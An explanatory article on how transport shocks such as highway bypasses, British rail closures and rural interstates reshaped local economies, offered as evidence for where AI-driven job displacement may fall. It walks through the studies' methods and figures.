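# What bypassed towns, closed railways and big-box stores suggest about where AI will disrupt local economies

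## How new infrastructure moves local economies, and how economists measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of the tasks in software, office and customer-service jobs, and some towns and cities depend on those jobs far more than others. Economists still mostly have to forecast where the losses and gains will fall. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists see no AI-driven wave of layoffs yet and expect displacement to have a larger impact after 2027. AI exposure scores estimate the share of a place's work tasks that AI could do or change, but a high score does not mean that jobs will disappear, as Indeed Hiring Lab notes of its own map of American metro areas.

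Forecasters have therefore turned to past shocks. *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio* (Jick and Usher, 2026) uses the steel city's decline as a warning. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* uses the same analogy in its title and accompanies an index of the jobs and income that each American metro area could lose. But a single famous city is a weak guide, because Youngstown comes to mind precisely because it declined, while a town that lost its mill and recovered would get little attention.

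Three other kinds of shock have left better records, because many places went through the same change while many similar places did not. One is the bypass, a road that carries through traffic around a town. Another is the closing of railways, above all in Britain. *The spatial impacts of a massive rail disinvestment program* (Gibbons, Heblich and Pinchbeck, 2024) found that a 10 percent loss of rail access there lowered local population by 3 percent relative to unaffected areas. The last is the arrival of a big-box store, a very large and cheap shop such as a Walmart, near a town's existing shops. None of these is automation, since a road changes the cost of reaching a customer and AI changes the cost of doing the work, but the comparison is useful to the extent that both let a supplier elsewhere take over what a local business used to do.

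### Traded work and local services

A new road's effect on a business depends on where its customers are. *If You Build It, Will They Come?* (Thompson 2005), a review of research on American highways, illustrates this with an example from Thompson's earlier work with Chandra. Two steel makers in different areas compete for customers in the car industry, and the state improves the road near one of them. That firm can now deliver its steel more cheaply. Its rival's costs stay the same, so the firm on the better road can win orders and expand. Steelmaking is traded work, meaning that most of its customers live or do business outside the area, as they do for software companies and call centers.

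Furniture shops are in a different position because they compete for the same households. Suppose a sofa costs $600 at the local shop and $540 at a better-run shop in the next town, and the trip there costs a household $80 in fuel and time. The household buys locally, because the sofa from the next town would cost $620 in total. If the new road cuts the cost of the trip to $50, that total falls to $590, and the local shop loses a customer it had kept only because it was close. The household saves $10 but still buys only one sofa, so total furniture sales in the two towns do not grow.

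Furniture shops belong to local services, along with restaurants, hairdressers, schools and other work for people nearby. Thompson classifies businesses by where their customers come from, not by industry, so a shop that sells mainly to tourists counts as traded work, as a steel maker does. By his reasoning, a road can expand traded work nearby, while local services mostly move from one place to another, though the earnings that Chandra and Thompson measured in rural counties fit this distinction less neatly. Traded work also brings in much of the money that residents spend in local shops, so a town that loses its main traded employer is in more danger than a town where one furniture shop has replaced another.

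### Market access

Thompson's examples involve a single road. To compare hundreds of towns on a whole network, economists calculate each town's market access, a measure of how many customers, suppliers or workers it can reach, with less weight on those who cost more to reach. A simple version is:

market access of a town = the sum, over all other towns, of population ÷ travel time

Suppose town B, with 20,000 people, is 20 minutes from town A, and town C, with 60,000, is 60 minutes from A. A's market access is 20,000 ÷ 20 plus 60,000 ÷ 60, or 2,000. If a new road cuts the drive between A and C to 40 minutes, C's contribution rises from 1,000 to 1,500 and A's market access rises to 2,500, a gain of 25 percent. If instead a railway closes and the trip between A and B takes 40 minutes, A's market access falls from 2,000 to 1,500.

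Researchers usually raise travel time to some power, which sets how quickly a town's influence falls as travel time increases. Before the road, B and C matter equally to A if the power is 1, but B matters three times as much as C if it is 2. The choice of power can change which towns appear to lose from the road.

The measure captures effects that a map of new roads or closed stations would miss. Gibbons, Heblich and Pinchbeck (2018) describe an index of this type that adds up the destinations a traveler can reach by rail, with less weight on longer journeys. A parish can lose access on this index without losing its own station, if a line further along closes. There is also evidence that distant markets matter. Redding and Turner's 2014 survey, *Transportation Costs and the Spatial Organization of Economic Activity*, describes a study by Donaldson and Hornbeck of about 2,200 American counties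 between 1870 and 1890. They found similar effects on farmland values whether they looked at a county's own railway connection or its market access, and the result held when they left nearby counties out of the market access calculation.

A rise in market access does not benefit everyone in a town. The road lets A's steel maker sell in C, but it also allows C's furniture shops to compete for customers in A.

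### Finding a fair comparison

Comparing towns that got a road with towns that did not can mislead, because governments do not assign roads at random. They may build where a place is growing and needs the capacity, or where a place is struggling and its politicians have asked for help. Redding and Turner infer from two studies that American highways tended to go to slower-growing cities, which makes roads look less useful in such a comparison than they were. The evidence they cite from China and Spain suggests the opposite, that roads tended to go to faster-growing places.

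When the Docklands light railway reached new areas of London in the late 1990s, house prices rose by about 2 percent for each kilometer cut from the distance to the nearest station. A conventional comparison of homes near stations with homes further away overstated this effect by a factor of three, probably because more valuable land was also more likely to get a station, according to Redding and Turner.

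Railway closures raise the same problem in reverse. Britain's network was losing money by the mid-twentieth century. Unprofitable lines closed first, and lines tended to survive where the population was already growing. If young people left a village after it lost its trains, they might have left anyway.

Difference-in-differences, the most common remedy, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose 60 percent of adults in a town have jobs before its railway closes and 52 percent have jobs ten years later. In a similar town that keeps its railway, the figure falls from 65 to 62 percent. The final gap between the towns is 10 points, but 5 of those points were there at the start. Employment fell by 8 points in the first town, but it also fell by 3 points in the town that kept its railway. The difference-in-differences estimate of the closure's effect is therefore a fall of 8 minus 3, or 5 points.

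That estimate is right only if the two towns would have followed parallel trends if both had kept their trains. Researchers can't observe this, so they check whether the trends were parallel before the closure, or they look for an effect where there should be none. Gibbons and colleagues ran the second check on stations that the government's 1963 Beeching report had marked for closure but that stayed open. They found no comparable effects there, which counts against the explanation that the places that lost their trains were already declining.

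When it is hard to believe that places with and without a new road would otherwise have grown in parallel, economists look for an instrumental variable, something that influenced where the road went but didn't otherwise affect how a place later fared. Around 1947, American planners drew up an interstate network under a mandate to serve military purposes. Suppose that counties on the plan were 50 percentage points more likely to get a highway than other counties, and later grew by 4 percent more. The plan changed whether a county got a highway in only half of them, so the effect of a highway is 4 ÷ 0.5, or 8 percent. Other researchers have used the railway map of 1898 and the routes of explorers from the sixteenth century onward in the same way. In a related approach, economists study only small places between two large cities, which got a highway because they happened to lie on the way.

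Redding and Turner consider these the best approaches available, but concede that their plausibility is sometimes disputed. If the military planners favored counties with promising factories, the calculation above counts growth from the factories as an effect of the highway.

Synthetic control is useful when only one place, or a few, went through the change and no other single place is similar enough for comparison. The researcher combines untouched places into a weighted mix, perhaps 50 percent of one county, 30 percent of another and 20 percent of a third, with weights chosen so that the mix closely tracks the affected county in the years before the store opened or the line closed. The gap between the county and the mix afterward is the estimated effect. Close tracking over many years makes the estimate credible, though a separate shock to the affected county in the same year would still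 distort it.

All these methods need places that the change did not affect. *Transport Infrastructure and Policy Evaluation* (Donaldson 2025) reports that economists seriously discuss whether such places exist, and concludes that researchers have to combine their estimates with theory. For example, if a new road draws trade into one county, that trade may come from the county next door, which is the one a researcher would pick for comparison.

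### Relative effects and national totals

Nearly every published figure in this literature is a relative effect, meaning the change in an affected place compared with an unaffected one. Suppose two counties have 10,000 jobs each, one of them gets a highway, and a study reports that the highway raised employment by 10 percent. That result is consistent with at least three different histories of employment in the two counties.

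| | Jobs in the highway county | Jobs in the other county | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 11,000 | 10,000 | +1,000 |
| Reallocation | 10,500 | 9,500 | 0 |
| Loss | 10,000 | 9,000 | −1,000 |

The gap between the counties is 1,000 jobs in every row. Redding and Turner give the general formula. If a road creates *a* jobs in the county that gets it and moves *d* jobs there from the comparison county, the measured gap is 2*d* + *a*. Each moved job counts twice because one county gains it and the other loses it. In the reallocation row *d* is 500 and *a* is zero, so a study would report 1,000 extra jobs when 500 had moved and none had been created. In the bottom row *a* is negative, which could happen if stores in the highway county took over trade that had supported 1,000 jobs next door and handled it with their existing staff.

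One estimate cannot separate the activity a road creates from the activity it moves from elsewhere. Better instruments do not help, since the problem would remain even if governments assigned roads at random. Researchers need a second comparison, for example with a third region that neither gained the road nor lost trade to it, but few studies make one. From the studies that can partly separate the two, Redding and Turner tentatively conclude that highways and railways in rural areas mainly draw activity away from more remote places, while in large cities relocation matters at least as much as new activity. Duranton and Turner (2026), in *Transportation Infrastructure and Urban and Regional Development*, judge that theory still rules out little about how transport shifts people among cities, and that the evidence from comparing countries is inconclusive.

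Redding and Turner add that a national highway system may leave no untouched third region. The same is probably true of AI, which businesses in every county can buy on the same day. Comparing more exposed counties with less exposed ones could then show which fared worse, but not whether the country as a whole had lost work.

Economists can estimate the national benefit of a small transport improvement without knowing which towns lose from it, so a town's decline does not prove that the country lost. Donaldson starts from Hulten's 1978 theorem that, in an economy without distortions such as monopoly or pollution, a small improvement to a road is worth roughly the productivity gain on that road multiplied by the share of national income spent on moving things along it. A 10 percent gain on a road that accounts for 0.5 percent of national income is worth about 0.05 percent of national income,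 wherever the shops and factories end up. This method is less reliable for large changes. Redding (2025), in *Evaluating Transport Improvements in Spatial Equilibrium*, compares conventional cost-benefit analysis with methods that allow activity to reorganize within a city, and shows that the results can differ substantially when transport costs change a lot.

### Places and people

A place effect is a change in an area's totals or averages, such as its population, number of jobs or typical wage. A person effect is a change for the people who lived there at the start, whether or not they stay. Either effect can occur without the other.

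A town's average wage can fall even when nobody takes a pay cut. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, of whom 400 earn $60,000 a year and 600 earn $30,000, so the average is $42,000. The town loses its railway, and 200 of the better-paid workers move to a city for the same pay. The town now has 20 percent fewer workers, and its average wage has dropped by more than a tenth, to $37,500. Local statistics can also understate the harm to workers. A town's job count can recover because newcomers fill new positions, while the people who lost the old ones never work again.

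Gibbons and colleagues found that British parishes that lost rail access became older and less skilled. This place effect could mean that young and skilled people left, that fewer of them arrived, or that those who stayed had less chance to train, and each would call for a different response. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need tax, payroll or census records that follow the same people from one address to the next.

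## Highway bypasses around small towns

Route 66 ran 2,448 miles from Chicago to Los Angeles, and many motels, diners and filling stations along it depended on through traffic. In the popular account, its towns died when the interstate opened and the drivers stopped coming. Some people expect the same from any bypass. *Methodology for Determining the Impact of Highway Bypasses in Oklahoma* (Rogers and Marshment, 2001) reports that when the state's transportation department proposed a bypass around Cordell, a town of about 2,300 people, the mayor feared a "death knell" for the town. The department dropped the plan.

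Under Thompson's classification, a motel that sells to passing drivers does traded work. A bypass diverts some of those drivers, so the danger to the town should depend on how much of its income came from them.

Most of the evidence on bypassed towns comes from places where a state moved an existing highway a short way out, rather than from the better-known towns bypassed by interstates. When Rogers and Marshment chose past Oklahoma bypasses to study, they excluded 17 towns bypassed by an interstate, including Clinton and Sayre on Route 66, because the state wanted forecasts for an ordinary highway. An interstate lets drivers skip a whole string of towns, so the evidence may understate what happened along Route 66.

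### Jobs in nine Kansas towns

Babcock and Davalos (2004), in *Case Studies of the Economic Impact of Highway Bypasses in Kansas*, studied nine towns in the eastern half of the state that got bypasses between 1990 and 1998. They matched each one with several similar towns nearby that had no bypass, and fitted an equation to its yearly employment from 1988 to 2001:

employment in the bypassed town = constant + *b* × bypass + a weighted sum of employment in the comparison towns

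The bypass variable is 0 before the road opens and 1 afterward, so *b* is the number of jobs the town gained or lost relative to the number predicted from the comparison towns. The t-statistic in the table is the estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, researchers call an estimate significant when its t-statistic is above about 2 or below about -2.

| Town | Population in 2000 | Bypass opened | Estimated change in jobs | t-statistic |
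|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Vale | 723 | 1997 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Cherryvale | 2,386 | 1998 | −62.9 | −1.22 |
| Fredonia | 2,600 | 1998 | −265.3 | −2.64 |
| Haven | 1,175 | 1998 | +16.1 | 0.28 |
| Peabody | 1,384 | 1998 | +15.8 | 0.82 |
| Pleasanton | 1,387 | 1990 | +80.2 | 1.28 |
| Sedan | 1,342 | 1997 | −70.5 | −1.60 |
| Towanda | 1,338 | 1998 | −235.9 | −1.51 |
| Troy | 1,054 | 1991 | +19.1 | 0.85 |

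Only the estimate for Fredonia, a loss of 265 jobs, is statistically significant, and Babcock and Davalos conclude that the bypasses had no significant effect on total employment. Losing that many jobs would be a disaster for a town of 2,600 people, but the bypass may not have caused the loss. Babcock and Davalos concede that the bypass variable also captures anything else that happened after the road opened, such as the closure of a major employer. The result could also be due to chance, since nine independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one significant result even if no bypass has any effect.

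The other eight results don't rule out an effect. In Haven, a town of 1,175 people, the estimated gain of 16 jobs has a standard error of about 58. A range of two standard errors either side runs from a loss of about 100 jobs to a gain of about 130. The nine estimates add up to a loss of 504 jobs, and Fredonia and Towanda account for 501 of them. The bypasses may have badly hurt two towns while the other seven saw little net change, or two employers may have closed for unrelated reasons. Fourteen years of data per town is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

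Babcock and Davalos also interviewed the owners and managers of 54 businesses that served travelers in the nine towns, and their answers were much gloomier than the employment figures. Three-quarters thought their sales would have been higher without the bypass, and two-thirds thought it had harmed the town as a whole. Respondents at all three motels, 93 percent of convenience stores and 82 percent of restaurants believed they had lost sales, compared with 42 percent at repair shops, which have more local customers.

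The interviewed owners could only guess how their businesses would have done without the bypass, and an owner whose sales fell in a bad year may blame the bypass because it was the most visible change in town. But the interviews could also understate the damage, since they left out owners who had already closed.

An earlier study by Burress (1996), *Impacts of Highway Bypasses on Kansas Towns*, suggests that some losses fade. Burress studied 21 small Kansas towns and estimated that the average bypass saved through traffic time worth more than $1 million a year. He used separate regressions on sales, payrolls and employment to look for local harm. Some restaurants, bars, motels and service stations lost business in the first two or three years, and other firms typically replaced those that closed. He found no long-term loss in the typical town, and some towns gained because firms that sold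 to outside markets could ship goods more easily. He warns that some of his samples were small and that individual towns may have suffered permanent losses.

### Sales in Texas towns

Sales respond faster than jobs, and in Texas they show clearer losses. Srinivasan and Kockelman (2002), in *The Impacts of Bypasses on Small- and Medium-Sized Communities*, compared 23 places that got bypasses between 1965 and 1990 with 19 that had none. All had between 2,500 and 50,000 residents, and each contributed nine years of data between 1954 and 1992. Their model predicts a town's sales per resident from its traffic, the statewide trend and, where they matter, local incomes and the nearest large city. It then adds an effect for the bypass:

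change in yearly sales per resident = *a* + *b* × traffic split

The traffic split is the share of approaching traffic that takes the bypass. The change in total retail sales per resident, in 2000 dollars, is $5,350 minus $17,200 times the split. At the 1992 average split of 47 percent, sales fall by about $2,730 per resident. Sales fall whenever the split is above 31 percent.

| Type of business | *a* | *b* | Change at a 47 percent split | Share of average sales | Split at which losses begin |
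|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All retail | $5,350 | −$17,200 | −$2,734 | −22% | 31% |
| Service stations | −$88 | −$757 | −$444 | −40% | Any |
| Eating and drinking places | $177 | −$675 | −$140 | −22% | 26% |
| Services | $654 | −$1,510 | −$56 | −3% | 43% |

The services row covers businesses ranging from motels and repair shops to lawyers, so it is a poor measure of lodging alone. It also leaves out a further loss that grows with the years since the bypass opened. The estimate for service stations is large but imprecise, and its *b* falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

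The retail result is harder to explain. Fuel and food account for about $580 of the $2,734, so most of the estimated loss fell on other shops, which sell mainly to residents. Residents may have used the faster road to shop elsewhere, as in the furniture example. But the estimate may also reflect some other difference between the two groups of towns, since those with bypasses had more traffic to begin with.

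In *Economic Impacts of Highway Bypasses*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (1992) matched 23 Texas towns that got bypasses with 23 that did not. Using regressions, they estimated that bypassed towns lost about 15 percent of fuel sales and 10 to 15 percent of restaurant sales. Total retail sales fell by about 20 percent where drivers could enter the bypass at only a few points. Yet when they simply compared the paired towns, they found no significant difference in sales.

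The simple comparison is compatible with the 15 percent loss that the regression found. Fuel sales per resident were $48 lower in the bypassed towns in the first five years after the bypasses opened, with a 95 percent range from a loss of about $148 to a gain of about $52. Average sales were about $610, so a 15 percent loss would be about $92, well inside that range.

### How travel businesses can lose while total employment holds

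A driver who stops for fuel or a quick meal usually has no other reason to be in town. Once the bypass opens, stopping there means leaving the highway, and the driver can find both further on. A faster road can also take trade from motels, because some drivers can now reach their destination before they need a bed. The bypass has little effect on hairdressers and schools, because the people they serve live nearby.

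The businesses that lose most from a bypass are usually a small part of the town's economy. In the Texas towns, retail was about half of all sales. Fuel made up 7 percent of retail sales, and food and drink made up 8 percent. If fuel sales fall by 40 percent and restaurant sales by 22 percent, the town's total sales fall by a little over 2 percent, which ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide.

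Employers do not cut jobs in step with sales. In the Kansas interviews, 55 percent of businesses reported lower sales but only 33 percent reported fewer workers. The Kansas employment records also cover only jobs subject to unemployment insurance tax, so they omit many self-employed people. A café owner who works alone can close without changing the town's recorded employment.

A bypass can offset some of a town's losses by making Main Street quieter and safer and by letting local manufacturers ship goods faster. New businesses along the bypass have offset less. Only four travel businesses opened along the nine Kansas bypasses between 1999 and 2001. Babcock and Davalos also describe a study by Handy and colleagues, which found that the bypass attracted little development in eight of ten Texas towns.

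### Which towns are worst placed

How much a bypass hurts a town depends more on the share of the town's sales that comes from through traffic than on the size of the road. Suppose two towns are bypassed and each loses half of its sales to through traffic. If those sales were 5 percent of the total in one town and 60 percent in the other, the first loses 2.5 percent of its sales and the second loses 30 percent. The second town also has fewer other businesses to hire the people who lose their jobs.

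Srinivasan and Kockelman report smaller percentage losses in towns with more traffic per resident, but this follows from how their model is built. It subtracts the same number of dollars from every town with a given traffic split, and that amount is a smaller percentage of sales in a busy town because its sales start higher.

Small towns are also more vulnerable because fewer drivers have business there. In a separate model of the traffic split, Srinivasan and Kockelman estimate that each additional 1,000 residents lowers the share of traffic taking the bypass by about 2 percentage points. A large city nearby raises that share, since drivers may prefer to stop in the city.

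The evidence on distance from the new road is weaker. Business owners in Kansas complained about bypasses several miles from town and about missing signs. Andersen and colleagues explain that extending water and power lines to a distant bypass may cost too much, in which case the town cannot easily build there. But Srinivasan and Kockelman used the lengths of the old and new routes as a rough stand-in for distance and found no reliable effect on sales in most of their models.

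A bypass's effect may also depend on whether the town was already growing or declining. In another Texas study that Babcock and Davalos review, Helaakoski and colleagues found that bypasses helped growing cities and further depressed declining ones. Bypasses may therefore amplify existing trends, though a declining city would probably have kept declining without one.

### The smallest and missing towns

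The Texas studies left out places with fewer than 2,500 people, although Andersen and colleagues note that almost half of the state's non-interstate bypasses are near such places. *Measuring Highway Bypass Impacts on Small Town Business Districts* (Rogers and Marshment, 2000) examines Stonewall, Oklahoma, a town of about 530 people that got its bypass in 1993. Stonewall levied its own sales tax, so the study could use tax records to measure local trade each year.

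Rogers and Marshment compared Stonewall with three overlapping groups of small towns nearby: the six with the most similar sales trends, the ten closest that were broadly similar, and the fifteen that met every condition for a match. Using difference-in-differences, they found no significant effect of the bypass on Stonewall's business district, which was already declining.

Stonewall is only one town, so its results are weak evidence. Its population fell by 23 percent in the 1980s, faster than the average in any of the comparison groups, so it may already have been doing worse than those towns. Its taxable retail sales were only about $2 million in 1992, so losing one shop with $200,000 in annual sales, for any reason, would have cut the total by 10 percent. Rogers and Marshment call their Oklahoma results inconclusive.

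Filling stations may also have closed because new federal rules required owners to bring their underground fuel tanks up to standard. Rogers and Marshment therefore used state tank records to compare closure dates with the dates of both the bypass and the tank deadlines. Without this check, a researcher could easily blame the bypass for a station that closed because its owner could not afford new tanks.

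Even sales tax records don't cover the smallest settlements. A filling station, a motel and a few houses along a desert highway would usually have no town government to levy a tax. The popular account is most plausible for settlements like these, which are also the hardest for researchers to measure.

*The regional economic impacts of bypasses*, a Purdue University dissertation, covers more than 60 bypasses in three Midwestern states. It uses employment by industry for each ZIP code, and its models include the areas around the bypassed towns. This design can help researchers distinguish jobs that disappeared from jobs that moved a few miles away, which the Kansas comparison cannot do.

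### Goulburn and the wrong culprit

Goulburn, an Australian town of about 21,000 people on the highway from Sydney to Melbourne, got its bypass in December 1992. Two years later the town was struggling, and the bypass seemed the obvious cause. For *Evaluation of the Economic Impacts of a Highway Bypass*, Parolin and Garner (1995) surveyed 198 local businesses in mid-1994 and asked them to separate the effect of the bypass from other causes, such as the recession.

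The owners attributed 58 lost jobs to the bypass, less than 1 percent of the town's employment, and 45 of those jobs were part-time or casual. They estimated that turnover fell by 13.1 million Australian dollars a year, about 5 percent of sales in the trades surveyed. Eight businesses, all dependent on highway trade, lost at least 40 percent of their turnover.

The town's larger losses had come earlier. Rail employment fell by nearly 400 between 1986 and 1991, and including cuts in other government departments, the public sector may have lost more than 800 jobs during the 1980s. Shoppers were also spending more in Canberra, the growing national capital nearby. A before-and-after comparison that ignored these changes could have attributed many times more damage to the bypass than local businesses reported.

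Counting the damage only from the bypass's opening can also understate the effect of earlier highway improvements. Engineers had been improving the highway since the mid-1970s, and the drive from Goulburn to the edge of Sydney had fallen from almost three hours to an hour and a half. Before the bypass opened, more drivers were already stopping in Yass, a smaller town further along. From 1990, three service centers opened on the highway, after the state dropped a policy against building them near towns. They sold fuel and food but offered no lodging, which may help explain why Goulburn's motels laid off nobody.

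Two forecasts of the Goulburn bypass's effects erred in opposite directions. A 1981 study predicted that the bypass would directly eliminate 165 to 210 jobs in the short term, about three times the number that business owners later reported. The official 1985 impact statement predicted almost no effect because it assumed that drivers would keep stopping in roughly the same places. By 1994, as much as 85 percent of highway traffic was bypassing the town.

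Yass soon lost its advantage. After it got its own bypass, 44 percent of its retail businesses reported lower sales, and 14 percent of jobs disappeared, according to an Australian survey that Srinivasan and Kockelman describe. They caution that road construction workers had left at about the same time and that a service station had opened near the bypass.

### Who owns the roadside, and who returns to it

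If spending moves from Main Street to a highway exit, different people may earn the profits. *The Road Decides Where the Money Goes* (Boyles, 2026), a descriptive count by a software engineer who makes a road-trip app, compares about 750,000 businesses near American interstate exits with those along three older roads. National chains ran 55 to 64 percent of the lodging near interstates, against 39 percent on US 27, 35 percent on US 1 and 22 percent on California's Highway 1. They ran 33 to 43 percent of the food businesses near interstates and 18 to 29 percent on the older roads.

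A count at one date cannot support Boyles's conclusion that a road's design decides who owns the businesses beside it. Highway 1 is a scenic coastal road and would attract unusual hotels under almost any design. A motel with a chain's sign may also belong to a local family that runs it as a franchise. Still, the pattern suggests that a town could keep its travel trade at a new exit while more of the profit goes elsewhere.

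Some Route 66 towns now market the old road as an attraction. *The Byways Report*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, marks the road's centenary in 2026 and describes young owners restoring historic filling stations in Miami, Oklahoma, and residents reviving the route in Clinton. These are selected success stories with no comparison towns, so they show that recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

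The report also quotes an estimate that a scenic route can bring in $250,000 to $450,000 in visitor spending per mile each year. But the estimate applies only to well-promoted routes with heritage sites, distinctive places to stay and plenty of places to spend money. A town that lost its motels and cafés decades ago would have to rebuild some of them first.

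## Rural interstates in the United States

Studies of bypassed towns mostly cover only the town itself, so they can miss jobs that moved to an interchange a few miles away. Economists who study the interstate highways usually compare whole counties, which are often large enough to contain both the old main street and the new exit. Researchers can also check whether the county next door lost what the first one gained.

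Congress authorized the 41,000-mile interstate system in 1956, mainly to connect large cities and serve national defense. A rural county could get an interstate simply because it lay between two cities, so researchers can compare such counties with similar ones off the route.

### Gains in highway counties and losses next door

Chandra and Thompson (2000), in *Does public infrastructure affect economic activity?*, studied 185 counties outside metropolitan areas that got an interstate after 1969 and 391 neighboring counties that did not. They tracked total earnings in each county from 1969 to 1993 and estimated a separate effect for each year of the highway's age. They used a second equation to estimate the effect on earnings in the neighboring counties, which most studies of roads leave out.

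Redding and Turner report that after 24 years, earnings in the highway counties were 6 to 8 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Thompson later gave a range of 3 to 10 percent for his own study. Both accounts put the loss in neighboring counties at 1 to 3 percent, and in both, the net effect on the region is close to zero.

A small percentage loss in neighboring counties can cancel a larger percentage gain in highway counties because there were about two neighbors for every highway county. Suppose each of the 576 counties started with earnings of $100 million a year. A 7 percent gain in the 185 highway counties would add $1,295 million, and a 2 percent loss in the 391 neighbors would remove $782 million. The region would gain $513 million, or 0.9 percent. If the gain were 6 percent and the loss 3 percent, the region would lose $63 million.

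Chandra and Thompson could not reject the hypothesis that the gains and losses summed to zero, but their estimates are also compatible with modest regional growth. Thompson's summary, that the highways moved activity around without adding to it, is therefore stronger than the statistics support. He does point out that the test favored finding a gain, because state and federal taxes paid for most of the construction and these counties bore little of the cost. Even so, the region showed no clear gain.

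The interstates could still be valuable even if their true effect on the region were zero, because much of the benefit of a road between two cities goes to the shippers and customers at either end. *Highways and Globalization* (Jaworski, Kitchens and Nigai) uses a model of trade among American counties and foreign countries to estimate that removing the whole system would cut the country's output by $421 billion to $578 billion. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but comparing rural counties with one another could not produce a national total.

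### Which counties and businesses gained

Gains from interstates varied widely among rural counties. *New highways as economic development tools* (Rephann and Isserman, 1994) compared counties that got an interstate with similar counties that did not, using data from 1959 to 1984. Earnings and population grew faster in highway counties that were near a large city or had a city of more than 25,000 people. In some places the extra growth continued for up to 20 years after the road was finished. Remote counties without a city of that size gained little or nothing.

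This pattern arises because a county an hour from a large city can attract commuters and warehouses once an interstate shortens the drive, while most of the new drivers passing through a remote county have no reason to stop. Thompson describes a similar result in Minnesota, where state highway spending raised employment in urban counties but not in rural ones.

Among businesses, the clearest gains were in trucking and retail. Michaels (2008), in *The Effect of Trade on the Demand for Skill*, studied about 2,000 mostly rural counties that had no highway in 1950. He used the 1947 highway plan as an instrument for which counties got an interstate. In a working-paper version, he estimates that trucking and retail activity per resident rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Redding and Turner note that Chandra and Thompson found increases of about the same size in these industries by a different method,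 which makes both results more believable.

Michaels was mainly interested in a prediction from international trade theory that when trade becomes cheaper, a place should specialize in goods that suit the workers it already has. A county with many educated workers should sell more goods that need their skills, which raises demand for those workers, while a county with few should specialize in simpler goods. He found this pattern in manufacturing, where the highways raised demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones only in counties that already had many skilled workers. A highway could therefore widen the differences between two rural counties that both gained from it.

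The evidence on reallocation is strongest for shops. Rephann and Isserman found that retail earnings rose in every type of highway county and fell in neighboring counties. In Chandra and Thompson's data, retail earnings rose in highway counties, but Thompson reports that they fell in highway counties and their neighbors combined. Both results fit the furniture example, in which a better road lets households drive past their nearest shop.

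The evidence on traded work is less clear. Thompson expected manufacturing to grow near a new road, and he reports that manufacturing earnings in the 2000 study rose in both highway counties and adjacent ones. But Redding and Turner describe the effect in that study as slightly negative, and Rephann and Isserman found no effect on manufacturing in either group of counties. At most, these studies suggest that interstates moved retail trade toward the exits and that the expected boom in rural factories may not have happened.

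### An army map and a longer record

Before 2023, studies of American highways mostly covered either rural counties or metropolitan areas, which left out about 1,000 counties that were neither. Frye (2023), in *Transportation Networks and the Geographic Concentration of Employment*, included them in a study of 3,071 counties from 1956 to 2016. For the years before 1964, he collected job counts by hand from archived Census Bureau reports.

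Frye had to account for two ways politics could distort the comparison. Officials may have favored struggling places when they chose the routes, and once Congress had settled the routes, state officials may have built the segments through struggling counties first.

For the routes, he used a map that the War Department drew up in 1921 under General John J. Pershing. The map followed the military priorities of the time, with straight lines between junctions and an emphasis on coasts and borders. Its planners could hardly have known which counties would prosper in the 1960s, but counties on the map were more likely to get an interstate later.

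To predict construction dates, Frye ranked each segment of the map by how much the rest of the network depended on it. For every pair of junctions, an algorithm finds the shortest route and adds one point to the score of each segment on it. In his simplified example with ten cities, the trip from New York to El Paso is 2,460 miles through Cheyenne and 2,540 miles through Jacksonville, so the segments from New York to Cheyenne and from Cheyenne to El Paso each gain a point. He then assumed that the government built the highest-scoring segments first, spending the same amount each year for 25 years. Governors could not have influenced the predicted dates, because these depend only on the map's geometry and the assumed budget.

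Frye estimates that jobs grew 0.7 percentage points a year faster in interstate counties using this instrument, and 0.4 points faster using a plain comparison with controls. Employment in the median interstate county rose by about 13,700 between 1956 and 2016, and he attributes 2,400 to 4,200 of those jobs to the highway.

The lower figure in that range comes from the plain comparison and the higher one from the instrumental-variable estimate, so the range is not a margin of error. The instrumental-variable estimate has a standard error of 0.3 points. Two standard errors either side of it gives a range of 0.1 to 1.3 points a year, or very roughly 600 to 8,000 jobs. Frye's finding that interstate counties outgrew the others is well supported, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

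The advantage was largest early on. In the instrumented estimates, interstate counties gained an extra 1.3 percentage points of job growth a year from 1956 to 1975 and 0.8 points from 1976 to 1995. After 1995, the estimate falls to 0.4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The early gains are surprising, since much of the network was still disconnected at the time.

Frye also found that interstates shifted the mix of workplaces toward larger ones. The shares with 50 to 99 and 250 to 499 employees rose while the share with fewer than 20 fell, which he describes as growth at the expense of small firms. Some small businesses probably lost to larger competitors. But the total number of workplaces also grew faster in interstate counties, and a shop that expands from 15 employees to 60 shifts the mix in the same way without any business closing. The figures cannot show how often each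 happened.

### Did the neighboring counties lose?

Frye found no general loss of jobs in counties next to an interstate. This seems to contradict Chandra and Thompson, but the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Chandra and Thompson | Frye |
|---|---|---|
| Counties | 576, all outside metropolitan areas | 3,071, urban and rural |
| Years | 1969–1993 | 1956–2016 |
| Outcome | Total earnings | Jobs and workplaces |
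| Highway counties | 6 to 8 percent higher after 24 years | 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more job growth a year |
| Counties next door | 1 to 3 percent lower | No detectable change |

The two estimates for neighboring counties are closer than they look once both are in the same units. Chandra and Thompson found a loss of 1 to 3 percent over 24 years, or about 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points a year. In Frye's comparison without the instrument, neighboring counties grew 0.1 points a year more slowly than counties further away, which adds up to a loss of about 2.4 percent over 24 years. With the instrument, the estimate is close to zero, but its standard error is 0.3 points a year, so it can't rule out a loss of the size that Chandra and Thompson found, or a gain of the same size.

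Frye also sorted counties into commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market. Counties without an interstate gained an extra 0.3 percentage points of job growth a year, mostly after 1975, if their zone included a metropolitan area. These counties are on the metropolitan edge, where employers could use the highway without being located on it.

In zones that had an interstate but no metropolitan area, counties off the highway grew a statistically significant 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly in the simple comparison. The instrumental-variable estimate is a loss of 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.2. Frye calls the evidence for losses weak and suggests that the earlier result applies only to shifts among rural counties. That seems the best reading of both studies. Rural neighbors probably lost a little and suburban neighbors gained, so the average across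 all neighbors is close to zero.

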